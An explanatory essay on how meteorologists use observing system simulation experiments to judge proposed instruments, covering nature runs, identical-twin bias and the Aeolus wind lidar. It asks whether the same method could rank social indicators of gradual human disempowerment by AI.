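# Using observing system simulation experiments to choose indicators of AI's effect on society

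## What is an observing system simulation experiment, and why use one to choose social indicators?

Artificial intelligence is changing how people work, how governments make decisions and where people get their information. Statistical agencies and researchers could track these changes with hundreds of measures, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, the money AI companies spend on lobbying, or the number of people who ask a chatbot instead of turning to a newspaper or a doctor. Each measure takes money and staff time, so nobody can collect them all. Some can be reconstructed years later, as lobbying spending can from old filings, but nobody in 2030 can go back to 2026 and ask a random sample of people how they form their opinions. Someone therefore has to choose what to measure before knowing the results.

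Weather agencies face a similar choice whenever someone proposes a new satellite, and their standard tool for making it is the observing system simulation experiment (OSSE). An OSSE tests a proposed measurement on synthetic data. The analyst treats one run of a computer model as the truth and works out what the instrument would have recorded there. Suppose a town can afford one traffic counter and wants to know how busy all its streets are. A planner simulates a day of traffic, so she knows the number of cars on every street. She works out what a counter on the bridge would have read, adds realistic counting errors, and gives a colleague only those readings. The colleague uses them to estimate the traffic on every street. They then repeat the exercise with the counter outside the station. The better place for the real counter is the one that gives an estimate closer to the simulated traffic,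 provided the simulated day resembles real ones.

Meteorologists would call the planner's invented day a nature run, a model run that stands in for reality. It need not match any real day, but Hoffman and Atlas (2016), in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, ask that its climate and storm tracks agree with those of the real atmosphere to within limits the analyst sets beforehand. The colleague uses a separate estimation model, which has no access to the nature run. Data assimilation combines that model's prediction with new measurements, giving less weight to values that are more uncertain. If the model predicts 20 degrees with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer reads 22 with a typical error of 1, the thermometer gets four times the weight, because weights are inversely proportional to the square of the error, and the combined estimate is 21.6 degrees.

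Forecasters estimate how uncertain a prediction is by running one model many times with different plausible starting values and parameters. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread represents the uncertainty. The system that Hoffman and Atlas describe uses 80 runs. When the spread is wide, forecasters know little, and a measurement justifies its cost by narrowing the spread around the right answer.

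Applying the idea to society requires two more terms. An indicator is a regularly measured number about society, such as labour's share of income. A coupling strength is a parameter for how much a change in one part of society affects another, such as how much political influence workers lose when their share of income falls by a tenth. Researchers can't measure a coupling strength directly and have to infer it, usually from several indicators over many years.

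Meteorologists have used OSSEs since the 1950s, according to Hoffman and Atlas (2019), and one purpose is to guide the allocation of resources (*Improving forecasts*). A 2017 United States law requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, to use OSSEs to assess the relative value of observing systems, and NOAA's *QOSAP Program* plans to run them for every satellite system the agency proposes. The results can lead agencies to reject a purchase. *Use of Observing System Simulation Experiments in the United States* (Zeng, Atlas and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal that would have required NOAA and the space agency NASA to spend $150 million each on one type of data. A joint OSSE established the minimum requirements the data would have to meet to improve forecasts. The agencies found that the available supply could not meet them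 and concluded that buying the data was not in the national interest.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

The case for trying something similar on society rests on a hypothesis about how its parts affect one another. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, politics and culture as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI system ever seizes power. In their view, these systems serve people tolerably well today largely because the systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and opinions need people to make them and pass them on. If AI removed that need, people would lose much of their influence.

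In the economy, AI systems would first take over labour and then the decisions about what to buy, build and fund. In politics, a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work would have little incentive to represent them, and could become an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs and voters cannot steer. In culture, large amounts of AI-made material would change which ideas spread, and some of it might exploit human weaknesses.

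Each of these losses would be a serious problem by itself, but Kulveit and colleagues also expect them to reinforce one another. Economic power shapes political decisions and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Workers whose income shrinks have less to give to unions, parties and newspapers. Weaker unions and parties win fewer rules on how firms may use AI, and firms then replace workers faster. A state with AI tools for influencing opinion can also make it harder for citizens to organise against any of this. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible in practice and, in the worst case, end in human extinction.

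They also proposed metrics for detecting it early. For the economy, these include labour's share of income and the share of gross domestic product attributable to AI. For culture, they suggest the share of content made by people rather than AI. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law without AI's help.

### Why coupling strengths matter

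Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis is about how strong these links are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people lose one unit of economic influence, that each unit lost there costs them 0.3 units of political influence, and that each unit of political influence lost costs them another 0.3 units of economic influence. The first loss then leads to a further economic loss of 0.09 units, then 0.0081, and the total settles at about 1.1. The two problems stay nearly separate, and a government can work on each separately. If both links are 0.9 instead, the same initial loss grows to about 5.3. If the product of the two links is one or more, the losses keep growing without limit.

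Small errors in the couplings also matter far more when the couplings are strong. Raising both from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the total from 1.1 to 1.2, while raising both from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 2.8 to 5.3. So if the couplings are strong, two people who agree about the first shock and nearly agree about the couplings can expect quite different futures.

Proponents of the hypothesis emphasize the links between economy, politics and culture. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes governments that chase visible crises and let their capacity for long-term thinking decay. He writes that such mechanisms "would remain locally contained if isolated" to single domains, and argues that the coupling between domains makes them dangerous. His remedies include "firewalls" such as capital controls and restrictions on corporate political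 speech. These expensive measures make sense if the links they cut are strong, but would do considerable harm for little benefit if the links are weak.

People who accept the spiral also disagree about where it begins. *Memetic Capture* (2026) places the start in culture, with distorted values producing distorted politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further. Its evidence is the effect of social media recommendation algorithms on political discourse and elections. Even if fully accepted, this evidence covers only the link from culture to politics.

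A critic can also dispute the sign of a link. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk and leave out feedback that would hold it back. People who lose ground tend to organise. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811–1812, to the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s, and to the Hollywood writers who bargained over AI in 2023. Such a response would make one coupling in the arithmetic above negative. If each unit of economic loss provokes a mobilisation that adds 0.9 units of political influence, and each unit of influence wins back 0.9 units in the economy, the total loss settles at about 0.55 of the initial shock. Jedlička's cases are good evidence that such a response occurs but weaker evidence of its size, since he grants that the direct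 impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a more relaxed view, guessing that such outcomes are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It asks whether societies could simply respond to the problems as they emerge. The answer also depends partly on couplings, because a government can respond to falling wages only if the fall has not already weakened the voters and institutions that would make it respond.

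Estimating the couplings would not settle all of the dispute. The same essay holds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a very good thing, which is a disagreement about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly cautions that deciding whether people have lost meaningful influence means judging which forms of influence matter, and adds that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. Finally, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* accepts the feedbacks but doubts that institutions and public understanding are healthy to begin with, citing a rise in the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. This objection is easier to accommodate, because an ensemble can vary the starting values as well as the couplings.

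### Many metrics and no ranking

Kulveit and colleagues proposed their metrics without a method for ranking them, and later writers have mostly added more metrics. Sahoo adds five, also without ranking them: the gap in speed between human decisions and AI recommendations, how long policy experts stay in prevention-focused jobs, how well institutions coordinate without AI, how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations, and how far policy drifts from what constituencies have endorsed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, look for patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, which nobody could have measured a few years ago. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves detection to future work, perhaps through time series forecasting or studies that follow the same subjects for years, and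 calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment.

Without a ranking, funders may choose the indicators that can be measured most precisely, usually economic statistics, even when others would be more informative. Labour's share of income and AI's share of output, for example, both describe the economy. Someone who already has one of them and wants to know how strongly the economy affects politics may learn more from a rough political indicator than from a second precise economic one, just as the town with the traffic counter would learn more by putting a second counter on a different road.

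An OSSE is one candidate for producing the ranking. An analyst would build a model society with fixed coupling strengths, hide those strengths from an estimation model, and see which synthetic indicators best allow it to recover them. Another option is an expert survey. Zeng and colleagues describe NOAA's Value Tree as a survey of subject-matter experts across the agency on how much each kind of observation contributes to its products. A similar survey for social indicators would need no model of society and would cost far less. But experts disagree about the couplings, and their answers would depend on their own beliefs about them.

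Zeng and colleagues call OSSEs for the global atmosphere mature, but say those for the ocean and other parts of the Earth system need further development. Most of this work tests whether a measurement improves a forecast. *Climate Observing System Simulation Experiments* (Weatherhead, 2016) came closer to estimating how strongly one process drives another, by proposing experiments on the observations needed to understand climate processes, feedbacks and long-term change.

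Nobody appears to have published an OSSE that ranks indicators of AI's effect on society. For now, any claim that lobbying spend would reveal more than labour's share, or the reverse, is an illustration that depends on the chosen model, and it has less authority than a weather agency's assessment of a satellite. Zeng and colleagues do recommend extending OSSEs to "societal impacts" by including social systems and the built environment in the model, but their aim is to trace how weather information passes through society to save lives and property. Their experiments would still evaluate instruments that observe the Earth.

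## How do meteorologists run such an experiment?

An OSSE extends the observing system experiment (OSE), a simpler test in which forecasters withhold real data from an existing instrument, rerun their forecasts and see how much accuracy falls. A proposed satellite has no data to withhold, so the analyst makes the same comparison with synthetic data from a nature run. Hoffman and Atlas date the current procedure to the early 1980s.

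### Producing the nature run

Analysts start a detailed weather model from real conditions on a chosen date and let it run for months or years without correcting it against later measurements. The simulated weather soon diverges from the real weather, but the analysts have a complete record of the simulation.

NASA produced the nature run behind NOAA's newer experiments. It covers May 2005 to June 2007 on a grid of almost 900 million cells, each 7 kilometres across and stacked in 72 layers. The run took just over 75 days on a NASA cluster, and its output, saved for every half-hour of simulated time, fills nearly 4 million gigabytes. According to NASA's *Non-hydrostatic 7 km Global Mesoscale Simulation*, the agency prescribed the sea-surface temperatures, the sea ice and the emissions from fires, volcanoes and human activity, so the simulated atmosphere can't change them. *The OSSE checklist*,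 Hoffman and Atlas's guide on NOAA's website for people who run OSSEs or use their results, warns that prescribing the sea temperature can leave the heat budget out of balance.

The checklist labels using a reanalysis a danger, even though it might seem safer. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining a model with measurements taken at the time. Where nobody took measurements, it is little more than a short model forecast, so simulated data from those places would give the estimation model almost no new information. Those are often the places that a new instrument is supposed to cover.

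The length of the run is a compromise. The checklist recommends at least a year, so that the experiment samples every relevant season. But Zeng and colleagues point out that a long continuous run is likely to drift from realistic conditions as the model's errors accumulate.

### Simulating the observations

The analyst next works out what every instrument would have recorded in the nature run, including existing instruments, because the value of a new one depends on what the others already supply. NOAA's system starts from a list of the times and places of real measurements, looks up the nature run at each of them, and calculates the reading. This is easy for a thermometer on a balloon. A satellite measures radiation rather than temperature, so the analyst needs a rule, called an observation operator, that turns the model's temperature, humidity and other variables into the radiation that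 would reach the sensor.

Times and places copied from real measurements may not fit the simulated weather. Clouds block some satellite readings, and the simulated clouds are not where the real ones were. Ships avoid storms, but a ship's real route may run through a simulated storm. Hoffman and Atlas want future systems to calculate each satellite's view from its orbit and to take flight paths from real days with similar winds. They also expect that future OSSEs may have to simulate reports from cars, mobile phones and social media, whose coverage depends on what people are doing. Social surveys have the same problem, since the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

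Readings straight from the nature run would be too accurate, so the analyst adds errors. Some are random and some are systematic, such as a sensor that always reads slightly warm. Others come from a mismatch of scale, because a weather station records a gust of wind while the model represents only the average wind over several kilometres. The errors of different readings can be correlated. If 100 stations make independent errors of 1 degree, their average is typically off by only 0.1 degrees, but if one shared fault affects them all, the average is still off by 1 degree. An analyst who treats shared errors as independent will overrate the data.

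The observation operator is another source of error. If the analyst uses the same operator to simulate and interpret the readings, any mistake in it cancels out, which would not happen with real data. The checklist therefore recommends using different operators, or at least perturbing one of them.

A proposed instrument has no record of real errors to copy, so Privé (2023), in *OSSEs*, advises testing a range of simulated errors. Zeng and colleagues suggest a best case and a worst case. The best case is usually the accuracy the designers expect. The worst case is harder to define because it depends on problems nobody has thought of.

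### Comparing runs with and without the new data

Meteorologists then run the estimation model twice over the same simulated period. The control run uses synthetic data from the existing instruments, and the experimental run adds synthetic data from the proposed instrument. In NOAA's system, the model makes a six-hour forecast, combines it with measurements taken within three hours of the time being forecast, and starts the next forecast from the result.

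The analyst scores both runs against the nature run. One simple score is the mean absolute deviation,

MAD = (1/N) × Σ |estimateᵢ − truthᵢ|,

which is the average size of the error over N places and times. If the control run's temperatures are off by 2.0 degrees on average and the experimental run's by 1.8, the new instrument has reduced the error by 10%. Forecasters can't calculate this for the real atmosphere, because they never have its complete true state and must score their forecasts against other imperfect measurements.

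The result depends heavily on the control run. Errico and Privé's *Some General and Fundamental Requirements for Designing Observing System Simulation Experiments (OSSEs)* lists a control run with few or no observations among the common shortcuts. Almost any instrument looks valuable compared with such a run, since even poor data are better than none. When the control run includes everything that forecasters already have, a new set of data is expected to bring only a modest improvement. Detecting it takes a long simulated period, because the weather varies so much from week to week. Privé and Errico's *Observing System Simulation Experiments* adds that the largest effects appear in the estimate of current conditions and in short forecasts.

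### Five conditions for realism

Hoffman and Atlas set five conditions that an OSSE must meet before its numbers deserve trust:

1. A state-of-the-art model generates the nature run.
2. That model differs from the estimation model in realistic ways.
3. The data assimilation follows current or future practice.
4. The simulated observations have realistic coverage and accurately calibrated errors.
5. The analyst validates the whole system, checking that its estimates and forecasts are about as accurate as real ones and that existing instruments help about as much as they do in reality.

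The condition on data assimilation matters because an instrument's usefulness depends on the system that receives its data. AIRS, an infrared sensor on one of NASA's satellites, measures 2,378 channels, of which the American forecasting system used 145 when Hoffman and Atlas wrote. Zeng and colleagues give an example from 2018, when satellite readings affected by cloud and rain brought no measurable benefit to the American system but were the most valuable source of data in the more advanced European one. An OSSE would have ranked those readings last if it used the American system and first if it used the European one.

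Validation is the only condition that compares the whole system's behaviour with real forecasts. Without it, the experiment shows only how one model responds to data from another.

### Calibration against real instruments

To validate the system, the analyst withholds an existing instrument's data from both real and simulated forecasts. Suppose the loss of one satellite increases forecast error by 4% in reality and by 6% in the simulation. The simulation then overstates the value of that satellite, and probably of similar instruments. Hoffman and Atlas note that the analyst can use such a comparison to scale down the predicted benefit of a new instrument, in this case by a third. The correction is less reliable if the new instrument differs much from the existing one.

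A better remedy is to find out why the two figures differ, and unrealistic simulated errors are a common cause. *Development and Validation of Observing System Simulation Experiments* (Errico, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and validation of NASA's baseline OSSEs, and Hoffman and Atlas explain how the group tuned the errors. The method compares each reading with the short forecast that the model made just before receiving it. The gap between them reflects both the error in the reading and the error in the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance of this gap is 1.5 square degrees for real balloon temperatures and 0.9 for error-free simulated ones. The analyst adds random errors with a variance of 0.6 to the simulated readings to make up the difference. Noisier readings can make the next forecasts slightly worse, which changes the 0.9, so the analyst repeats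 the calculation until the real and simulated variances match. In a test of NOAA's newer system, one round removed any statistically significant difference for balloon temperatures.

Systematic errors are harder to tune. If real readings are on average half a degree warmer than the forecasts, the thermometers may read too warm or the forecasts may be too cold. An analyst who adds half a degree to the simulated readings could be attributing the model's error to an accurate instrument.

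Tuning also has limits. Privé and Errico say that analysts can easily match the number of observations, and fairly easily match the gap between readings and forecasts, because they control the simulated readings directly. The size of the corrections that the data produce is harder to match. The accuracy of longer forecasts depends mainly on errors in the model, so analysts can't tune that accuracy without changing the model. A system can therefore match reality on the statistics that are easy to adjust and still give a wrong estimate of how long an instrument's benefit lasts.

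### Why identical twins mislead

In most of the earliest OSSEs, before the 1980s, the same model produced both the nature run and the forecasts. Meteorologists call this arrangement an identical twin, and Hoffman and Atlas say it typically led to overly optimistic results. Real forecasts go wrong partly because of errors in the starting values and partly because of errors in the model's equations. In an identical twin, the forecast model's equations exactly match those behind the nature run, so once the data have corrected the starting values, the model carries the correction forward almost perfectly.

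*Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019) measured the distortion in a study of the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers made all their estimates with one ocean model. The truth came from a different ocean model in one set of experiments, and from the same model with different starting values, boundary conditions and winds in the other. They gave the estimation model weekly satellite data on the height and temperature of the sea surface. In some runs they added profiles of temperature and salinity, measured at many depths down to 1,000 metres. The table shows how much the data reduced the average error compared with a run without data.

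| Quantity | Different models, satellites only | Different models, satellites and profiles | Same model, satellites only | Same model, satellites and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-surface height | 51% | 51% | 59% | 57% |
| Temperature | 29% | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| Salinity | 11% | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| Currents | 25% | 26% | 46% | 46% |

Using the same model on both sides nearly doubled the apparent benefit of the satellites for currents and salinity. It also halved what the profiles added for salinity, from 12 percentage points to 6. Yu and colleagues conclude that an identical twin experiment overstates the benefit of satellites and understates that of profiles. They attribute this to both models relating the surface to the deep water in the same way, which lets surface data alone correct most of the errors below and leaves less for measurements at depth to add. The evidence that profiles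 are undervalued is clear for salinity but not for temperature, where they added 4 points with different models and 5 with the same one.

An identical-twin experiment can distort the ranking of instruments because it exaggerates some instruments' benefits more than others. In the Gulf of Mexico, it favoured the instrument that measures its target indirectly over the one that measures it directly. An identical-twin OSSE of society could have the same flaw. For example, it might overrate economic statistics as a measure of political influence because both models contain the same assumed link between the two.

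The bias can also make new data look less useful than they are. According to the checklist, when the two models are too similar, a small amount of data may already give such good estimates that more data can barely improve them. This fits the results from the Gulf, where the first data added looked more useful than they were and some of the later additions looked less useful than they were.

To test whether the forecasting model is too similar to the nature run, analysts start it from the nature run's exact conditions and check whether its errors grow about as fast as they do in real forecasts. NOAA's forecasting model predicted NASA's nature run slightly better than it predicted the real atmosphere, but Hoffman and Atlas judged the difference small enough to rule out a twin problem. Such tests can miss problems, though. In Yu and colleagues' identical twin experiment, the error in sea-surface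 height grew by 0.040 centimetres a day, close to the 0.042 they measured against real satellite data, but the results were still misleading. They recommend also checking that the data help about as much in the simulation as in reality.

### Swapping the models in the MAGIC study

Meteorologists who use two different models must still choose which one represents the truth. Gerdener, Ewerdwalbesloh and colleagues (2026) used each model as the truth in turn in *Advancing global water cycle science with the upcoming MAGIC satellite mission*. MAGIC will consist of two pairs of satellites, with launches planned for 2029 and 2032. The satellites will detect changes in the water stored on land, including soil moisture and groundwater, from tiny changes in gravity. MAGIC should produce a map every five days, compared with every month for current missions.

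For Europe, the researchers used two land models, CLM3.5 and eCLM. First eCLM supplied the truth and CLM3.5 received the synthetic satellite data, and then the researchers swapped the models' roles. Each model kept its own weather inputs, so the truth and the estimates also differed in rainfall and temperature.

The two arrangements gave different results for the Danube floods of 2006. When CLM3.5 received the data, monthly maps increased the estimated runoff by about 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres a day. Five-day maps increased it by 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres a day and made the flood peak earlier. When eCLM received the data, the runoff fell, as expected, because each model was moving towards the other. But the change was much smaller, and the timing of the peaks hardly moved. Gerdener and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the soil. CLM3.5 has about 3 metres of soil above a simple groundwater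 store, while eCLM has up to 8 metres of soil, so a correction to the total amount of water spreads over more layers and affects the rivers less. With only one of the two arrangements, a reader could easily have attributed an effect of the model to the satellites.

Swapping roles is an easy check for anyone who already has two models, but it can't reveal an assumption that both models share. CLM3.5 and eCLM are two generations of the same family of models, so the experiment is closer to a fraternal twin experiment than to a test with unrelated models. In another part of the study, on plant growth in Spain, Portugal and eastern Europe, the researchers used eCLM for both the truth and the estimates, because a second model would have taken too much computing time. To create a difference, they ran the truth simulation with the weather of 2002–2004 and the estimation model with the wetter weather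 of 1996–1998. More frequent water data improved the estimates of plant growth, particularly in the dry Iberian Peninsula. But the researchers point out that both simulations used the same equations for how plants respond to water, so the experiment did not test that response independently.

That response is a coupling between water and vegetation. Estimating its strength would take a different kind of experiment, one aimed at the model's parameters.

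### Cheaper and narrower variants

A full OSSE takes a lot of resources, so research groups have developed several alternatives. One of these, the quick OSSE, covers a specific case, such as one hurricane. It can help people understand that case, but Zeng and colleagues strongly advise against using it to choose instruments, because an instrument that helps with one storm may help little over a whole season.

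The US Naval Research Laboratory has experimented with historical OSSEs, which use real data from the existing instruments and simulate only the new ones, using a different model. Analysts then don't have to simulate the whole observing network, and they can study weather that really happened. Zeng and colleagues again caution against basing design decisions on the results.

Besides making forecasts, NASA wants to understand how processes work and how parts of the Earth system affect one another. A forecasting OSSE is poorly suited to that, so NASA uses two further variants. A sampling OSSE tests whether an instrument would measure often enough, and in enough places, to answer a particular scientific question. A retrieval OSSE tests how much scientists could learn about the quantity of interest from the raw readings. Both have plausible counterparts for social indicators. An analyst could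 use the first to compare a yearly survey of chatbot use with a monthly one, and the second to test how well the answers indicate whether people could manage without the chatbot.

All these methods need a new run for each candidate, which takes a lot of computing when there are many. Forecast sensitivity to observations avoids this by scoring all the observations at once. After the period covered by a short forecast has passed, the method calculates how much each observation, or group of observations, reduced or increased the forecast's error. One version traces the error back through a simplified form of the model and works only for forecasts of up to a day or two. Another uses the ensemble and later observations.

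The method can also identify data that make forecasts worse. Researchers at the University of Maryland used it to find and delete the most harmful observations, for example the worst 10%, and their forecasts improved considerably. With real data it can score only instruments that already exist, but analysts can also apply it to the synthetic data inside an OSSE. Zeng and colleagues report that the Maryland group found this combination much more useful than an OSSE alone. Scoring every candidate in a single run would help someone with fifty possible indicators. However, each score describes what an observation contributed alongside all the others. This can differ from what forecasters would lose without it, because the remaining data might make up part of the loss.

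### Questions that carry over to other fields

Hoffman and Atlas wrote their checklist for weather, but they expect users to adapt it to other geophysical subjects, and many of its questions would apply to any OSSE. Is the nature run long and detailed enough to contain the phenomenon of interest? Does it realistically represent everything the analyst needs to simulate the measurements? Are the added errors realistic, including their biases and correlations? Can the estimation model reproduce the phenomenon at all? If it can't, the experiment will produce nothing useful, according to the checklist. Privé says more bluntly that, at a minimum, nobody should run an OSSE unless they can model the phenomenon, simulate the new observations and assimilate them.

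The checklist also covers whether the analyst has documented the nature run's faults. Every nature run has some, but one with unrealistic clouds may still be good enough for testing an instrument that clouds don't affect. The analyst has to say which conclusions the faults rule out.

Moradi, Prive and colleagues (2023) complain in *Leveraging Observing System Simulation Experiments for Satellite Instrument Design* that instrument teams typically keep working on OSSEs until they get the results they want. Errico and Privé warn that customers may prefer a poor OSSE to a good one. An organisation seeking funding for its own social indicator would have the same incentive, which is a reason to settle the design and the scoring rule before running the experiment.

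The most general test in the checklist is whether the nature run could pass as a "random draw from reality". The analyst collects a statistic, such as the number of cyclones per year, for the past several years or decades. She then replaces a randomly chosen real year with a year from the nature run, and repeats this many times. If the simulated year stands out, or if adding it noticeably changes the statistics, the OSSE's results may be unreliable. For example, a simulated year in which every cyclone missed North America would fail this test.

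An analyst could apply the same test to a simulated year of wages, lobbying or news reading. If a simulation of a recent year failed, that would be evidence against the model. A simulated year from a future in which AI does much of the work might stand out from real years because the model is wrong or because society has changed, and she could not tell which from past data alone.

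## Have the verdicts of these experiments held up?

OSSEs have a good record of predicting whether an instrument will improve weather forecasts. There is less evidence that they can predict the size of the improvement, and the answer to one of the oldest questions in the field has changed with the model used.

### Can temperature measurements reveal the wind?

In the 1960s, meteorologists wanted to know whether satellites that measure only temperature could help estimate the wind. A column of warm air is thicker than one of cold air, so temperature differences create pressure differences at the same height. Air starts to move towards the lower pressure, and the Earth's rotation deflects it until it flows roughly along the lines of equal pressure. This deflection vanishes at the equator, so temperature should be a weaker guide to the wind there.

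In 1969, the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues tested the idea by running a two-layer model of the atmosphere for 170 simulated days, inserting its temperatures into a 60-day run, and measuring how much the wind error fell (Diggikar, Halem and Raman, 2026, *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*). The winds moved closer to the truth at every latitude, but the temperatures had to be accurate to about 0.25°C near the equator, while errors about ten times larger were tolerable at 49° north. The same model produced both the truth and the estimates, so this was an identical twin experiment.

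Later mathematical work supported the idea for simplified versions of the atmosphere. In 1977, Ghil and colleagues showed that in one such system the history of the pressure field determines the wind exactly, even at the equator. But in 2000, Halem, one of Charney's co-authors, and his colleagues used a more detailed NASA model and found that temperature data still gave good corrections to the winds outside the tropics, but would have had to be unrealistically accurate to do so inside them.

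Atlas (2017) reports in *Core Science Keynote on Observing System Simulation Experiments* that the early OSSEs provided an analysis of data requirements for the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international effort to improve forecasting. Diggikar and colleagues add that the findings on latitude still influence how accurate and frequent the readings of modern temperature sounders must be.

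### Predictions that real data later tested

If temperature can't reveal tropical winds, satellites might have to measure wind directly. OSSEs in 1985 supported this, since wind profiles corrected errors more effectively than temperature profiles. The average gain in the Northern Hemisphere was modest, but an average score would hide much of the benefit. Hoffman and Atlas report that about one case in ten brought a significantly better forecast of weather systems over the United States.

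Experiments with real data have since partly supported the 1985 ranking. *The expected NWP impact of Aeolus wind observations* (Horányi, 2013) describes experiments at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that removed readings from weather balloons, aircraft and ground-based wind profilers, then restored either the winds alone or the temperature and humidity data as well. Winds greatly improved wind forecasts, especially in the tropics, but temperature and humidity readings helped significantly more with temperature forecasts at lower levels. The ranking therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The comparison slightly favours wind, because the profilers measured only wind.

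Hoffman and Atlas list two cases in which meteorologists could compare an OSSE's predictions with data from the real instrument. In the first, OSSEs predicted the relative value of a European and a NASA scatterometer, satellite radars that estimate wind at the sea surface from the roughness of the water. Real data confirmed the prediction after launch. The experiments also helped researchers develop a better way of assimilating these winds, which led to the first improvement in forecasts from scatterometer data. In the second case, OSSEs predicted how much AIRS, NASA's infrared sensor, would help and how important it would be to remove the effect of clouds from its readings. Real AIRS data later confirmed both predictions.

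These are successes, but Atlas himself led much of the work, and the summary gives no predicted and measured figures to compare. Nobody appears to have published a full list of OSSE predictions with their outcomes, so readers can't tell how many were wrong.

A more systematic check is to apply the same change to a real and a simulated observing network. Ide, Boukabara and colleagues did this for July and August 2014 in *Validation and Calibration of an Observing Systems Simulation Experiment (OSSE) System*. They cut the polar-orbiting satellites to three and then to two, and combined about a hundred standard forecast scores into one summary. The losses in forecast skill were very similar in the simulated and real networks, even though the researchers had added no errors to the synthetic readings. This is good evidence that the system can be used to estimate the effect of losing familiar satellites.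 Estimating the effect of a new kind of instrument is a harder test, because its errors are unknown.

### Wind lidar and the Aeolus satellite

Aeolus, which the European Space Agency launched in August 2018, provided that test. It was the first satellite to carry a Doppler wind lidar. The instrument fires an ultraviolet laser into the atmosphere and measures how moving air molecules, cloud droplets and dust shift the frequency of the returning light. It measures the wind in only one horizontal direction.

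*ADM-Aeolus Doppler wind lidar Observing System Simulation Experiment* (Stoffelen, Marseille and colleagues, 2006) tested the lidar's design over 15 simulated days, more than a decade before launch. Adding the lidar improved 14 of the 15 daily forecasts. The experiment simulated all the conventional observations of 1993 but only a limited set of satellites, so the researchers considered the result realistic only for the Northern Hemisphere, where most weather balloons fly. Elsewhere the control run had too little data, which would have exaggerated the lidar's usefulness.

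Stoffelen and colleagues expected Aeolus to launch in 2008, but it was delayed. In the meantime, engineers changed the laser from bursts to continuous operation and planned to reduce its energy by a third, at least at the start of the mission. Horányi therefore reports a new assessment, which used real wind readings but kept only the wind along a single direction, to resemble Aeolus data. These readings typically provided 70–75% of the benefit of full wind measurements, with the largest gains in the tropics. Accurate winds improved forecasts considerably, but winds with a systematic error of 2 metres per second made forecasts considerably worse.

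Once Aeolus was in orbit, ECMWF could measure its value by running forecasts without its data. *The NWP impact of Aeolus Level-2B winds at ECMWF* (Rennie and Isaksen, 2024) found that Aeolus, in its best period, reduced errors by 0.5–2% in forecasts up to three or four days ahead in the tropics and polar regions. This is a large effect for one instrument that supplied less than 0.5% of the observations. On a measure that scores all observations at once, Aeolus at its peak contributed about as much as the worldwide network of weather balloons.

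Forecasters elsewhere also benefited. *Impact of assimilating Aeolus observations in the global model ICON* (Martin, 2023) reports that errors in short forecasts fell by 0.1–0.6% in the Northern Hemisphere and by up to 1.6% in the tropics and Southern Hemisphere when the forecasts were compared with conventional observations. Compared with a reanalysis, forecasts of up to five days improved by 2–4% globally. Reitebuch (2025) also describes a clear benefit across several forecasting models.

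The 2006 OSSE was therefore right that Aeolus would help. Its count of improved forecasts can't be converted into a percentage reduction in error, so we can't use the later measurements to check whether it got the size of the benefit right. It also couldn't assess the benefit in the tropics or the Southern Hemisphere, where it turned out to be largest.

The instrument's errors mattered as much as the models. The mission's target for random error was about 2.5 metres per second, but readings from clear air were typically off by about 6. Rennie and Isaksen estimate that the benefit might have doubled at the intended accuracy. So even an OSSE with perfect models could have predicted twice the real benefit if it assumed that accuracy.

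The warning about systematic errors also proved correct. In the first months, Aeolus helped less in the tropics than expected, and Rennie and Isaksen later attributed this largely to systematic errors of 1–2 metres per second. In autumn 2019, researchers traced much of the problem to small temperature differences across the telescope's main mirror, and in April 2020 they began correcting the operational data for this effect. Nobody would have put that fault into a simulation, but testing a plausible range of systematic errors had shown how much damage such an error could do.

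### Verdicts that nobody can check

An OSSE that leads an agency to reject a proposal is hard to evaluate, because the agency never collects the data. One example is the joint study that persuaded NASA and NOAA not to spend $150 million each on one type of data. Zeng and colleagues cite it as a successful use of OSSEs in a major decision, but the agencies can't know how much the data would have improved their forecasts.

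The study's conclusion was easier to defend than a precise forecast of benefit because it depended on whether the data met a minimum quality. An error in the simulation would have changed the conclusion only if it had lowered that minimum enough for the data to pass.

Such decisions will continue, because the 2017 law on OSSEs, as published by GovInfo, requires one before the government acquires a major observing system, or buys major new commercial data, with a lifetime cost above $500 million. NOAA and NASA have also used an OSSE to estimate the value of placing new sounders in an early-morning orbit. If agencies buy only the instruments that OSSEs favour, they will have many chances to discover that an instrument was overrated but few to discover that one was underrated.

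### Inconclusive and conflicting results

OSSEs have done worse where the models are poor. Zeng and colleagues report that studies of the observing network in the tropical Pacific Ocean are usually expensive and "often inconclusive". They blame large systematic errors in the ocean models and the models' dependence on simplified rules for processes too small to simulate directly. When a measurement doesn't help such a model, an analyst can't easily tell whether the measurement contained little information or the model couldn't use it.

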